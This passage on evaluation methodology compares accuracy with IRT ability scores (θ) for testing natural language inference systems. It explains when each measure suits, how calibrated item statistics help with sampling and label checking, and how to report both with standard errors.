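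Accuracy is better for estimating how often a system will be wrong, provided that the test pairs resemble those it will be used on. It is also safer for a system that may be stronger than every respondent used to calibrate the items, as is usual with a new leading model. Running a whole NLI test set is often practical, since a system only has to return one of three labels per pair. With 10,000 pairs, the sampling error in accuracy is already small, so IRT can do little to reduce it.

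θ is more useful when each answer is expensive, for example because the system reasons at length or a person has to grade the result. It also suits frequent tests of similar systems, such as checkpoints from one training run, and comparisons between systems that answered different pairs from one calibrated pool. For comparisons with people, it puts the result on a scale that shows how hard the pairs were for them, although the share of workers with a lower weighted score is easier to defend than a claim about human ability.

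Even someone who reports only accuracy can use item difficulty to draw a stratified sample and low or negative discrimination to find pairs whose labels need checking.

Reporting both accuracy and θ takes little extra work if a system has already answered a full test set that contains calibrated pairs. Accuracy should come from the full set or a random sample of it, and θ from the calibrated pairs. Both should be reported with standard errors. If one system has higher accuracy and another has higher θ, and both differences are larger than the errors can explain, the first system is probably ahead on pairs that do little to separate strong from weak respondents. A researcher can then read those pairs to find out whether they have bad labels or test something the scale doesn't measure.
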